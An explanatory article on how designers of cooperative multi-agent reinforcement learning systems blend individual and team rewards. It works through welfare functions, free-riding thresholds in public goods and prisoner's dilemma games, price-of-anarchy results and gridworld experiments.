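# Team rewards and blended rewards in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

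## What a team of learning agents is asked to maximise

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Engineers apply it to teams of robots, city traffic lights, the players on one side of a video game and, more recently, language models that work out an answer together. The designer of such a team has to decide how to measure the group's success and what numerical reward to give each agent as it learns. Giving every agent the group's score as its reward often works poorly, and so does rewarding each agent only for its own results, so many designers mix the two.

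### From one agent to several

A single reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards over time, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 now and another of 10 two steps later give a return of 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1.

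The standard model for several agents is the stochastic game, or Markov game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) obtains it from the single-agent model by replacing the single action with a joint action, which has one component from each agent, and the single reward with a list of rewards, one for each agent. All agents act at the same time and the next state depends on all their actions, so each agent's return depends on every agent's policy. Each agent has its own return to maximise, and usually no joint policy is best for all of them. One can instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

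An equilibrium can leave every agent worse off than if they had all cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs Garrido-Merchán uses, two agents who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives a total of 2 instead of the 6 they would get by cooperating. Researchers call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates.

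Agents that all receive the same reward have no conflict of interest. If each agent also sees only part of what is going on, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Garrido-Merchán illustrates it with two rescuers and a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. Both receive 10 if they both enter the victim's door, −10 if they both enter the other one, and a penalty if they split up. A best joint policy exists because they share one reward, but neither rescuer knows what the other has seen. If each follows its own signal, both are correct 64% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and they split up the remaining 32% of the time. Their expected reward is therefore 6 minus 0.32 times the penalty. If the penalty exceeds 18.75, the rescuers do better to agree on a door beforehand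 and ignore their signals, even though they are guessing which door to choose.

A shared reward does not guarantee that agents who learn separately will find the best joint policy. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents each choose among three actions and share the payoff: 10 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second, 4 if both choose the third, −20 if one picks the first and the other the second, and 0 for any other pair. Early in training, when the partner is still choosing at random, the first action earns −3.33 on average, the second −4.67 and the third 1.33. Each agent therefore drifts towards the third, and the pair ends up with 4 instead of 10. The agents have learned to be careful around an unpredictable partner, without any shirking or conflict of interest.

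### Scoring the group

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the returns of all agents into one number for how well the group did. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) recalls the Bergson–Samuelson framework from economics, in which any such formula rests on value judgements. Three formulas are common: the sum of the returns (utilitarian welfare), the smallest return (egalitarian or Rawlsian welfare) and the product of the returns (Nash welfare). Suppose three agents could receive either returns of 10, 10 and 1 or returns of 6 each. Utilitarian welfare is higher for the first outcome (21 against 18), while egalitarian welfare (1 against 6) and Nash welfare (100 against 216) are higher for the second.

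| Rule | (10, 10, 1) | (6, 6, 6) | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 21 | 18 | (10, 10, 1) |
| Minimum | 1 | 6 | (6, 6, 6) |
| Product | 100 | 216 | (6, 6, 6) |

The sum favours the outcome with three more units in total, even though one agent has almost nothing. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) argues that strictly maximising the sum might oblige a healthy person to donate a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains a life and the donor loses less than that. The minimum has the opposite problem. It gives the same score to (10, 10, 1) and (6, 6, 1), though the first is better for two agents and worse for none.

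The product responds to proportional changes in returns. Moving from (10, 10, 1) to (6, 6, 6) multiplies one return by 6 and the other two by 0.6, so welfare more than doubles (6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 2.16). *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) notes that maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. A return near zero pulls down the whole score, and a single zero makes the product zero however much the other agents gain. Two negative returns also multiply to a positive number, so anyone who uses the product must first make sure that all returns are positive.

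Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue formally for the product. They require a welfare measure to rise when some agent gains and none loses, to be independent of how the agents are numbered, to vary continuously, and to rank two policies using only the ratio between each agent's returns under the two. They prove that, given at least four actions in every state, only the product and measures that rank policies exactly as it does meet all four requirements. The ratio requirement contributes most to this result, and the two outcomes above show how it excludes the sum and the minimum. If the third agent's reward is recorded in a unit ten times smaller, the outcomes become (10, 10, 10) and (6, 6, 60). The second outcome now has the larger sum (72 against 30) and the first has the larger minimum (10 against 6), so the change of units has reversed both rankings.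 The second outcome still has the larger product (2,160 against 1,000).

The requirement is reasonable if the rewards are satisfaction scores from different owners, because those scores have no common unit. If every agent's reward counts pallets moved or apples picked, a unit means the same thing for each agent, and a designer has little reason to want a ranking that ignores this common unit.

The objective can also be a compromise between these three formulas. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trains agents on a shared objective with a parameter α. The objective becomes the sum as α approaches 0 and the minimum as α grows without limit; in the standard version of this family, α = 1 corresponds to the product. For the two outcomes in the table, the preference switches just below α = 0.5. Another compromise is generalized Gini welfare, a weighted sum that gives lower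 returns larger weights.

The choice can also matter in trained agents. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares learning methods in Clean Up, a game where agents must keep a river clean so that apples grow. Picking the method with the highest total return gives 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65, while picking by Nash welfare gives 1,353 apples and a Nash welfare of 270. The gap of 52 apples is small next to the spread of the first figure, ±316, so the fairer division involves practically no loss of apples. Selection by Nash welfare did worse in another game, Commons Harvest, where it favoured settings in which the agents were equal because they all produced no more than ordinary self-interested learners do.

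### The group's score and the agent's reward

A welfare function determines how to judge the group but not what to train each agent on, and in practice the two often differ. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (Wang, Damani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of traffic signals. Each signal learns from the length of the queue at its own junction, while the city judges the whole system by average travel time. A short local queue is a decent proxy for fast travel, and a signal can learn from it quickly, but the signal can also shorten its queue by pushing cars to the next junction.

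The source of an individual reward also matters, because the reward sometimes represents an interest that somebody really has. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes football players who all want their team to win. If each player also earns a bonus for every goal he scores, he may shoot when a pass would have been better for the team. The bonus is income for the player, so an account of how well the group did has to include it, and a training method that teaches players to disregard it costs them money.

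In other cases, a designer adds an individual reward only to speed up learning. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five agents to play as a team in the video game Dota 2, with each agent controlling a character called a hero. The aim was to win, but a single win or loss after some 20,000 steps gives little information about which steps were good, so each hero also earned 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained and lost 1 when it died. Gold matters here only as a means to winning. If the team wins more often with poorer heroes, that policy is better, and the designer can remove the reward for gold once it is no longer needed for learning. In the football example, the individual bonus may be a permanent part of the problem.

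### Blending the two rewards

Berner and colleagues used a formula that covers everything between purely individual and purely shared rewards. Write ρ_i for the individual reward of agent i and mean(ρ) for the average over all n agents. Agent i then trains on

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τ·mean(ρ).

The parameter τ is called "team spirit" or, more plainly, team weight. At τ = 0, each agent receives only the reward it earned itself, and at τ = 1, every agent receives the average of all the agents' rewards.

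The formula understates how much of an agent's own reward it keeps, because that reward also sits inside the average. Writing the average out gives

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + (τ/n)(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + … + ρ_n),

and collecting the terms in ρ_i leaves a weight of (1 − τ) + τ/n on the agent's own reward and τ/n on that of each other agent. For a team of five the weights are as follows.

| Team weight τ | Weight on own reward | Weight on each other agent's reward |
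|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In every row, the own weight plus four times the other weight equals 1, so blending redistributes the team's total reward without adding to it. The relative weight that a given τ puts on an agent's own reward depends on the size of the team. At τ = 0.5, an agent's own reward counts 3 times as much as a partner's in a pair, 6 times as much in a team of five, and 101 times as much in a team of a hundred.

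Some designers use the team's sum where this formula has the mean. The sum is n times the mean, so a reward of (1 − w)ρ_i + w·(ρ_1 + … + ρ_n) equals (1 − w)ρ_i + wn·mean(ρ), and the team part is n times as large as the weight w suggests. To put it on the common scale, divide by the total of the two coefficients, which leaves the ranking of policies as it was:

τ = wn / (1 − w + wn).

A "half and half" mixture of an agent's own reward and the team sum has τ = 0.83 with five agents and τ = 0.99 with a hundred. Mixtures that use an average excluding the agent itself also need a correction. In a pair, half one's own reward plus half the partner's weights both agents equally, so τ = 1, even though the mixture looks like an even compromise between self and team.

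The way rewards are recorded can have a similar multiplying effect. In the Dota 2 system, a win gave each of the five heroes a reward of 5, so the team average rose by 5, whereas a death subtracted 1 from a single hero's reward and lowered the average by only 0.2. Berner and colleagues point out that when τ is 1, a reward recorded for the whole team totals five times as much as one of the same size recorded for a single hero.

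The formula also implies a judgement about welfare. For a fixed number of agents, maximising the mean is the same as maximising the sum, so the blend pulls agents towards utilitarian welfare and no other. It can also hide the inequality it produces. At τ = 1, individual rewards of (10, 10, 1) become (7, 7, 7) after sharing, and the minimum of 7 is higher than the 6 from the equal outcome (6, 6, 6). A designer who cares about the worst-off agent therefore has to compute the minimum from the individual rewards before sharing.

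Training directly for the minimum or the product of the agents' returns requires a different team reward, and taking the minimum or product of their rewards at each step is not enough. Suppose one agent earns 1 in the first step and 0 in the second, while its partner earns 0 and then 1. The smaller reward is 0 in both steps, but each agent's return is 1, so the minimum of the returns is also 1. Mandal and Gan observe that, for this reason, the usual methods that build up a value step by step do not carry over directly.

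### Credit assignment and free-riding

Since Berner and colleagues wanted their agents to maximise the success of the whole team, one might ask why they did not set τ to 1 from the start. The difficulty is credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent's actions caused a shared outcome. (A single agent faces a version of it too, when it has to work out which of its own earlier actions paid off.)

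Even with full information, it is not obvious how much credit each agent deserves. Garrido-Merchán imagines three agents clearing a warehouse. Working alone, the first two would move 10 pallets each and the third would move 4. The first two together would move 26, either of them with the third would move 16, and all three would move 36. An equal split credits each agent with 12. Without the third agent, the team would move 10 fewer pallets, so perhaps it deserves credit for 10, but the same test credits each of the others with 20, for a total of 50 when the team moved only 36. Averaging what each agent adds over every order in which the three could join the team gives 14.67, 14.67 and 6.67, which add up to 36. This calculation, the Shapley value, requires the result of every possible sub-team, which agents in training rarely have.

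The agents learn from the shared reward, which is noisy. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that the individual rewards of n agents vary independently and by the same amount, and that agent i finds a better action that raises its own reward by d and affects nobody else. At τ = 1, the shared reward rises by only d/n, while the random variation shrinks only by a factor of √n. Agent i therefore needs about n times as many trials to notice its improvement as it would with its individual reward. For a team of five, that is 5 times as many at τ = 1, about 1.8 times at τ = 0.8 and only 1.1 times at τ = 0.5. Real agents' rewards are not independent, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is that most of the increase occurs close to τ = 1. This agrees with the report by Berner and colleagues that a lower team weight made the learning signal less variable early in training. Wang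 and colleagues add that an agent with a limited view may receive a low shared reward because of a teammate it cannot see.

When τ is low, an agent gets little reward for helping others. If the better action is a pass that raises a teammate's reward by d, the passer receives only τd/n from that gain, which is zero when τ = 0.

An agent in a team may stand idle for two different reasons. One is free-riding by incentive, where the agent does not contribute because its own reward is higher when others do the work. A flatmate who never washes up does this, knowing he will enjoy a clean kitchen whoever cleans it. The other is a failure of learning. A lazy agent gains nothing by idling but stops contributing because the shared reward gives it too poor a learning signal. A trainee cook could end up in this position if his only feedback were an equal share of the evening's tips. He wants the tips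 to be high, but his first sauces hold up the other cooks, and the tips dip on the nights he tries. He can't tell which part of his work was at fault, so he stops trying, though with practice he would have earned everyone more. Du and colleagues list the lazy agent among the problems of teams with a joint reward, and free-riders on public goods among the social dilemmas.

An idle agent looks the same whether its incentive favours idling or it has failed to learn to work. To distinguish the two cases, we can hold the other agents' policies fixed and compare the idle agent's training reward with the reward it would get for working competently. The incentive is at fault if competent work would bring a lower reward, and learning has failed if it would bring a higher one.

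Raising τ weakens the incentive to free-ride. In the prisoner's dilemma at τ = 1, an agent facing a cooperator receives 3 if it cooperates and 2.5 if it defects, and an agent facing a defector receives 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it gains nothing by defecting. Depending on the game, a lower τ may be enough to remove the incentive to defect. But raising τ is likely to make the lazy agent problem worse, because it makes the agent's own contribution harder to distinguish from everyone else's.

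## A public goods game worked by hand: how much team reward stops free-riding

Five agents each hold one unit of money and decide, without seeing what the others do, whether to pay it into a common fund. The fund triples what it receives and divides the result equally among all five, including agents who paid in nothing. Each agent ends up with 3 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. Economists call this a public goods game, and it is simple enough that we can calculate the team weight τ at which free-riding is no longer profitable.

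### The threshold for contributing

An agent that contributes gives up 1 and gets back a fifth of 3, which is 0.6, so its own reward falls by 0.4. The other four agents gain 0.6 each, so the group's total rises by 2 and its mean by 0.4. These amounts don't depend on how many others contribute. At τ = 0, an agent always does better to keep its money, so nobody contributes in the only Nash equilibrium.

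With a blended reward, contributing changes the agent's reward by (1 − τ)(−0.4) + τ(0.4). This is zero at τ = 0.5 and positive above it, so the agent gets more from contributing than from free-riding when the team reward has more than half the weight.

The same steps work for n agents and any multiplier m between 1 and n. Contributing changes the agent's own reward by m/n − 1 and the mean by (m − 1)/n, so it pays when

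(1 − τ)(m/n − 1) + τ(m − 1)/n ≥ 0.

Multiplying by n and collecting the terms in τ gives m − n + τ(n − 1) ≥ 0, or

τ ≥ (n − m)/(n − 1).

At exactly this value, the agent is indifferent. The last column of the table shows the weight that an agent at the threshold gives its own reward, divided by the weight it gives each other agent's reward.

| Agents n | Multiplier m | Threshold τ | Own reward relative to another's |
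|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.96 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.41 | 73.5 |

With fifty agents and a multiplier of 3, a contributor gets back only 0.06 of its unit, so it needs much more team reward to make up for the loss. A larger group doesn't always need more team reward, though. If the multiplier grows with the group so that a contributor still gets back 0.6, the threshold falls slightly, to 0.41.

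Setting τ at the threshold of 0.96 instead of 1 avoids most of the extra noise from team reward, because each agent still counts its own reward about three times as much as any other agent's. By the earlier rough estimate, an agent in a team of fifty needs about 6 times as many trials to notice an improvement in its own work at τ = 0.96 as at τ = 0, compared with 50 times as many at τ = 1.

Agents may also contribute part of what they have. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the fund multiplies each agent's contribution by a larger factor up to a certain amount and by a smaller factor beyond it. With five agents and factors of 4 and 2, the first part is worth contributing once τ reaches 0.25, and the rest once τ reaches 0.75. Between these values, agents contribute up to the amount where the factor drops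 and keep the remainder.

### The prisoner's dilemma and a general rule

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b, with b larger than c. Cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by c and raises the pair's mean by (b − c)/2. It pays when −(1 − τ)c + τ(b − c)/2 ≥ 0, which simplifies to

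τ ≥ 2c/(b + c).

With b = 5, the threshold is 0.33 if cooperating costs 1, 0.57 if it costs 2, and 0.75 if it costs 3. As the cost approaches the benefit, the threshold approaches 1, because cooperation then adds almost nothing to the total reward.

Radke and colleagues also consider agents that share rewards only within their own sub-team and do not know whether their next partner belongs to it. An agent that cares only about its sub-team should cooperate if the probability of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c). This is the same expression as before because sharing fully with a teammate met with probability 0.5 has the same effect, on average, as sharing with everyone at τ = 0.5. The calculation covers a single round, and in repeated play their learning agents sometimes cooperated even where the calculation favours defection.

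Both thresholds are instances of a rule that Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, derive for one-step games. Take the joint action that is best for the team and suppose that one agent considers switching to something else. It has no reason to switch if

τ > private gain / (private gain + loss to the team).

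In the five-agent public goods game, an agent that withholds its money gains 0.4 and lowers the mean reward by 0.4, so the threshold weight on the team reward is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects gains c and lowers the mean by (b − c)/2, so the threshold is again 2c/(b + c).

The condition has to hold for every agent and every action it might switch to, so the most tempting switch determines the threshold. Durugkar and colleagues consider agents with their own preferences about how to do a shared task, like musicians in an ensemble. Suppose a violinist would gain 1 by playing louder, which would reduce the ensemble's reward by 4, and would gain 3 by playing faster, which would reduce it by 2. Preventing the first switch requires a τ above 0.2 and preventing the second requires a τ above 0.6, so the violinist's threshold is 0.6. The cellist may have a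 different threshold, and the rule allows each agent its own weight.

The threshold can also depend on what the other agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, an agent facing a cooperator gains 2 by defecting and lowers the mean from 3 to 2.5, so the threshold is 2/2.5 = 0.8. An agent facing a defector gains 1 by defecting and lowers the mean from 2.5 to 1, so the threshold is 1/2.5 = 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.8, each agent's best reply is the opposite of the other's action. If both agents play fixed actions, one cooperates and the other defects in equilibrium. Their total is then 5, compared with 2 below this range and 6 above it. A designer who raised τ from 0 to 0.6 and looked only at the total might not notice that the cooperator's own payoff was 0.

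### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure the same kind of threshold in different units. They add α times the group's total to each player's payoff and define the selfishness level as the smallest α (strictly, the lower limit of the values) at which some outcome with the highest possible total becomes a Nash equilibrium without randomised choices. To find it, they divide a player's gain from leaving the best outcome by the resulting loss in the group's total, and take the largest ratio. If several outcomes are best, they use the one that needs the smallest α.

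In the five-agent public goods game, the gain is 0.4 and the total falls by 2, so the selfishness level is 0.2. Apt and Schäfer's conversion to a weight on the mean is

τ = αn/(1 + αn),

and with α = 0.2 and n = 5 this gives 1/2, as before. With fifty agents, the selfishness level is 0.47 and τ is 0.96. As the group grows without limit, the selfishness level approaches 0.5, while τ approaches 1.

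For a prisoner's dilemma with n players, in which each cooperator pays c and gives b to every other player, Apt and Schäfer find a selfishness level of c/(b(n − 1) − c), which converts to τ = nc/((n − 1)(b + c)). With b = 5 and c = 3, the threshold falls from 0.75 for two players to 0.47 for five. It falls because each new member receives a full benefit of 5 from every cooperator, whereas in the public goods game with a fixed multiplier, a new member only takes a share of the same amount.

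Some games have an infinite selfishness level, which corresponds to τ = 1. Apt and Schäfer show that this is true of the tragedy of the commons, in which players overuse a shared resource, because players can vary their use by tiny amounts. When total use is at its best level, a slight increase by one player benefits that player but barely lowers the group's total payoff, which is flat at its peak. The ratio of gain to loss therefore has no upper limit.

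A blend can recover most of the lost reward even when the selfishness level is infinite. Suppose that two farmers graze x and y animals on a common pasture, measured in suitable units, and that each unit is worth 1 − (x + y). The highest possible total is 0.25. At τ = 0 they graze 1/3 each and together get 89% of that total. At τ = 0.5 they graze 0.3 each and get 96%, and at τ = 0.9 they get 99.8%. They reach the exact optimum only at τ = 1.

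### Shared output and private effort

In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström published a related result about moral hazard in teams. Moral hazard means that people take less care or make less effort because others bear part of the consequences. In his model, team members share what they produce, but each bears the burden of their own effort, and nobody can observe how hard anyone else works.

Suppose five workers each choose an effort e, produce e units and bear a cost of e²/2. The surplus (output minus effort costs) is highest when each chooses e = 1, where a little more effort would add as much cost as output. If they split the output equally, each receives only a fifth of what their extra effort produces, so each chooses e = 0.2 and the surplus is 0.9 instead of 2.5.

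Holmström proved that no way of dividing the output solves the problem if effort varies smoothly and the whole output always goes to the team. To choose the right effort, each worker would have to receive the full value of any small change in output. But the five workers' shares of that change must add up to its value, so they can't each receive all of it.

Unlike an equal share of the output alone, a full team reward (τ = 1) stops free-riding, because it also shares the effort costs. If each agent's individual reward is its share of the output minus its own cost, and the designer blends these rewards in the usual way, each agent chooses e = 1/(n(1 − τ) + τ). For five agents, the results are as follows.

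| Team weight τ | Effort per agent | Team surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |

Effort rises gradually with τ, with no threshold at which the agents start to work, and most of the increase comes at high values of τ. For a team of robots, the designer would have to count each robot's fuel or wear in the team reward. If the robots share the credit for deliveries but each robot's fuel use lowers only its own reward, they have the same reason to hold back as Holmström's workers.

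Holmström's remedy uses an outsider who keeps the output if it falls short of a target. The contract could pay each of the five workers 1 if they produce 5 units and nothing otherwise. A worker who does his part then ends up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and gains nothing by slacking. A designer of learning agents does not need the outsider, because rewards in training are only numbers and do not have to add up to the output. Each agent can receive the whole team's output minus its own cost, and will then choose e = 1.

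Another weakness of the contract with a target is that the team can stay idle even though all five workers would be better off working. If the other four do nothing, the fifth would have to produce all 5 units himself, at a cost of 12.5, to earn 1, so he does nothing either.

### Good intentions and bad equilibria

The stag hunt is the standard example of this problem. Two hunters can catch a stag together or hunt hares separately, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. In the version below, a hunter is also tempted to desert because he catches more hares when the other hunter isn't hunting them too.

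| Own choice, partner's choice | τ = 0 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stag, hare | 0 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Hare, stag | 5 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Hare, hare | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At τ = 0, a hunter always does better hunting hares, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. From τ = 0.4, he no longer gains by deserting a partner who hunts the stag. At τ = 1, deserting lowers his reward by 1.5, and the two hunters have the same interests. But even at τ = 1, if both are hunting hares, each receives 3 and would receive only 2.5 by switching to the stag alone. Both hunting hares is therefore an equilibrium at every value of τ.

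Raising τ can still make the good equilibrium easier to reach. At τ = 0.4, a hunter should hunt the stag only if he is certain that his partner will too. At τ = 0.7, a probability of 0.625 is enough, and at τ = 1, a probability of 0.25 is enough. Agents that begin by choosing at random would therefore tend towards the stag at τ = 1 and towards hares at τ = 0.7. This problem does not arise in the public goods game, because the effect of a contribution does not depend on what the others do.

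The selfishness level doesn't account for this difficulty, because its definition requires only that some equilibrium be optimal. Durugkar and colleagues likewise note that other equilibria may exist when their inequality holds.

An agent can stand idle even when everyone wants the same thing. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives an example that we can picture as two guards and two gates. The first guard can watch either gate, the second can watch only gate 1 or do nothing, and the team's score is the number of gates watched. Suppose the first guard watches gate 1 and the second does nothing. The second can't raise the score by joining the first, and the first can't raise it by moving to gate 2, because gate 1 would then be empty. However much the guards care about the team, the score stays at 1 instead of 2 unless one of them makes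 a move that brings no immediate gain.

### When altruism makes the worst case worse

Chen and colleagues show that a higher τ can do harm, and the clearest example involves sharing the cost of a facility. Suppose five agents can each use a cheap facility that costs 1 in total or an expensive one that costs 10, and the users of a facility split its cost. All five are using the expensive one, at 2 each. A selfish agent would leave, since it would pay only 1 to use the cheap facility alone. Now suppose the agent gives equal weight to its own cost and the group's total cost, which corresponds to τ = 0.83. Leaving saves it 1 but raises the total from 10 to 11, because the others still pay for the expensive facility. The agent therefore no longer has a reason to leave. All five can remain in an arrangement that costs ten times as much as necessary, whereas with selfish agents the worst equilibrium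 costs at most five times as much.

The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Researchers have studied it most in congestion games, where players choose among resources, such as roads, that become more costly as more players use them. If these costs rise in a straight line and players are selfish, the price of anarchy can be as high as 2.5. Chen and colleagues extend a result from 2010 on players who put a weight of 1 − α on their own cost and α on the total. The worst case is then

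(5 + 4α)/(2 + α),

which is 2.8 at α = 0.5 and 3 at α = 1. (This α is again a weight on the total, not on the mean.)

The reason is the same as with the shared facility. A driver who could save time by changing roads may stay where she is because she would delay the drivers already on the other road. Her consideration for them preserves a traffic pattern that selfish drivers would have broken up, even if everyone would be better off if they all changed together.

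The best equilibrium, by contrast, tends to improve. Chen and colleagues prove that its cost is at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible cost, a bound that falls from 2 for selfish players to 1 for fully altruistic ones. Altruism therefore widens the range of possible outcomes, so a designer who raises τ has more reason to care about which equilibrium the agents reach. The figure of 3 is a worst case over all games of this type, and a particular road network may do much better. In the simpler case where every player picks one resource from the same list, such as a machine to run a job on, the worst equilibrium also improves, from 4/3 of the lowest cost to exactly the lowest cost.

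Mixing altruistic and selfish agents is a different problem. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied traffic made up of many tiny units, some fully altruistic (benevolent self-driving cars, for example) and the rest fully selfish. On the class of road networks he analysed, the altruists could do the most harm when they made up exactly half of the traffic, and the harm disappeared as their share approached 0 or 1.

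A public plan might help if the problem is that agents react to the bad pattern of play around them. In *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, each player considers the costs it would impose on the others if they were following an announced plan, rather than the costs it imposes on them given their current choices. If the plan is optimal and players weigh these costs equally with their own, every equilibrium is optimal. However, the designer has to know the optimal plan already, and finding one is often the purpose of training.

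### Extra rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged

A blend is meant to change what is in an agent's interest. Sometimes a designer wants only to give agents more frequent feedback, without creating new incentives. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, is a way to do this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer a robot is to its destination. Whenever the state changes from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

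γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the starting state has potential 2 and the final state has potential 0. An agent that first moves to a state with potential 5 receives an extra reward of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. When it then reaches the final state, it receives 0 − 5 = −5, or −4.5 after discounting, so the extra rewards add up to −2. If the agent had stayed in the starting state for the first step, it would have received −0.2 and then −1.8 after discounting, which also adds up to −2. On any route, the potentials of the states in between cancel out, so the total is −Φ of the starting state as long as the final potential is zero.

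Shaping therefore adds the same constant to an agent's return whatever the agents do. An agent gains or loses exactly as much by changing its policy as it would without shaping, so the Nash equilibria stay the same, even if each agent has a different potential.

This limits what shaping can do about idle agents. It may help a lazy agent learn sooner which of its actions are useful, but it cannot remove the incentive to free-ride, because an agent that gained 0.4 by withholding its contribution still gains 0.4. A plain bonus of 0.4 for contributing would remove that gain, but only because the agent keeps the bonus. Shaping may also affect which of several equilibria the agents find. A potential that rises as the hunters approach the stag could lead them to try hunting it together, although hunting hares remains an equilibrium.

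### Thresholds in games that agents learn

In a video game with thousands of steps, nobody can work out the gain from defecting in advance, so Willis and colleagues estimate the threshold by training agents. In their blend, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward, and the other agents split the rest equally. In the notation used here, s = (1 − τ) + τ/n, so τ = n(1 − s)/(n − 1).

One of their games is Commons Harvest, in which agents pick apples from patches that grow back more slowly the fewer apples are left, and never grow back once they are bare. Willis and colleagues first trained agents on their individual rewards, starting with one agent and adding others until there were seven. Groups of two to four kept the patches alive, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven. An agent gets the whole benefit of an apple it picks but shares the loss from slower regrowth with everyone, so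 its own part of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

They then raised the team weight in steps, continuing each time from the agents they had already trained, and looked for the lowest weight at which the total reward was not statistically worse than the best. They did the same in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. The table gives the average total over five training runs, with their values of s converted to τ.

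| Team weight τ | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.82 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.88 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.91 | 524 | 4,289 |

In Commons Harvest, the total nearly doubles between τ = 0.78 and τ = 0.82, so the threshold lies between them. For Clean Up, Willis and colleagues place it between 0.82 and 0.88, but the increase is more gradual and the estimate less certain. They treated a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value at τ = 0.82 was 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the threshold would have been between 0.78 and 0.82 here too.

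These thresholds also depend on how the agents behave at the start. Willis and colleagues began with selfish groups to find a weight at which agents would leave a bad equilibrium. When they began with agents that had only played alone, groups learned to cooperate at a team weight slightly below the threshold, though more slowly, but did not learn to cooperate without any reward sharing. In both games, the agents did best at the estimated threshold rather than at τ = 1. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger individual reward makes credit assignment easier, which fits the estimate for the public goods game, but they did not test this separately.

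In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards did not help. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give 1 to the eater, or green ones, which give 2 split among everyone. Even a selfish agent does better with green ones in the long run, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and the other agents later eat those too. The game therefore only resembles a public goods game, in that a green mushroom immediately brings the eater just 0.4. Agents trained in the full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, because they never discovered the benefit of green ones, which came many steps later. They learned to eat green ones when Willis and colleagues first trained them in small groups, where each agent's share of a green mushroom is larger.

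## Small gridworlds: one shared reward, and why one agent may stop learning

A full team reward (τ = 1) gives agents no reason to free-ride, but they can still learn badly from it. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) studied this with pairs of agents in small mazes. They named the lazy agent problem and proposed a way for agents to learn from a team reward without each having to account for all of it.

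### Three games for two agents

Sunehag and colleagues designed three maze games. Each agent sees only four squares ahead and two to either side, and chooses among eight actions such as stepping and turning.

- In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends of a map and each must reach a goal at the other end. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to back out. The team scores a point whenever an agent reaches its goal.
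- In Fetch, the agents carry items from the far side of the map to a drop point near their start. The team scores 3 for a pick-up and 5 for a drop-off.
- In Checkers, a wall of lemons stands between the agents and some apples. The first agent scores 10 for the team with each apple and −10 with each lemon, while the second scores only 1 and −1. The second agent should therefore clear away lemons and leave the apples to its partner.

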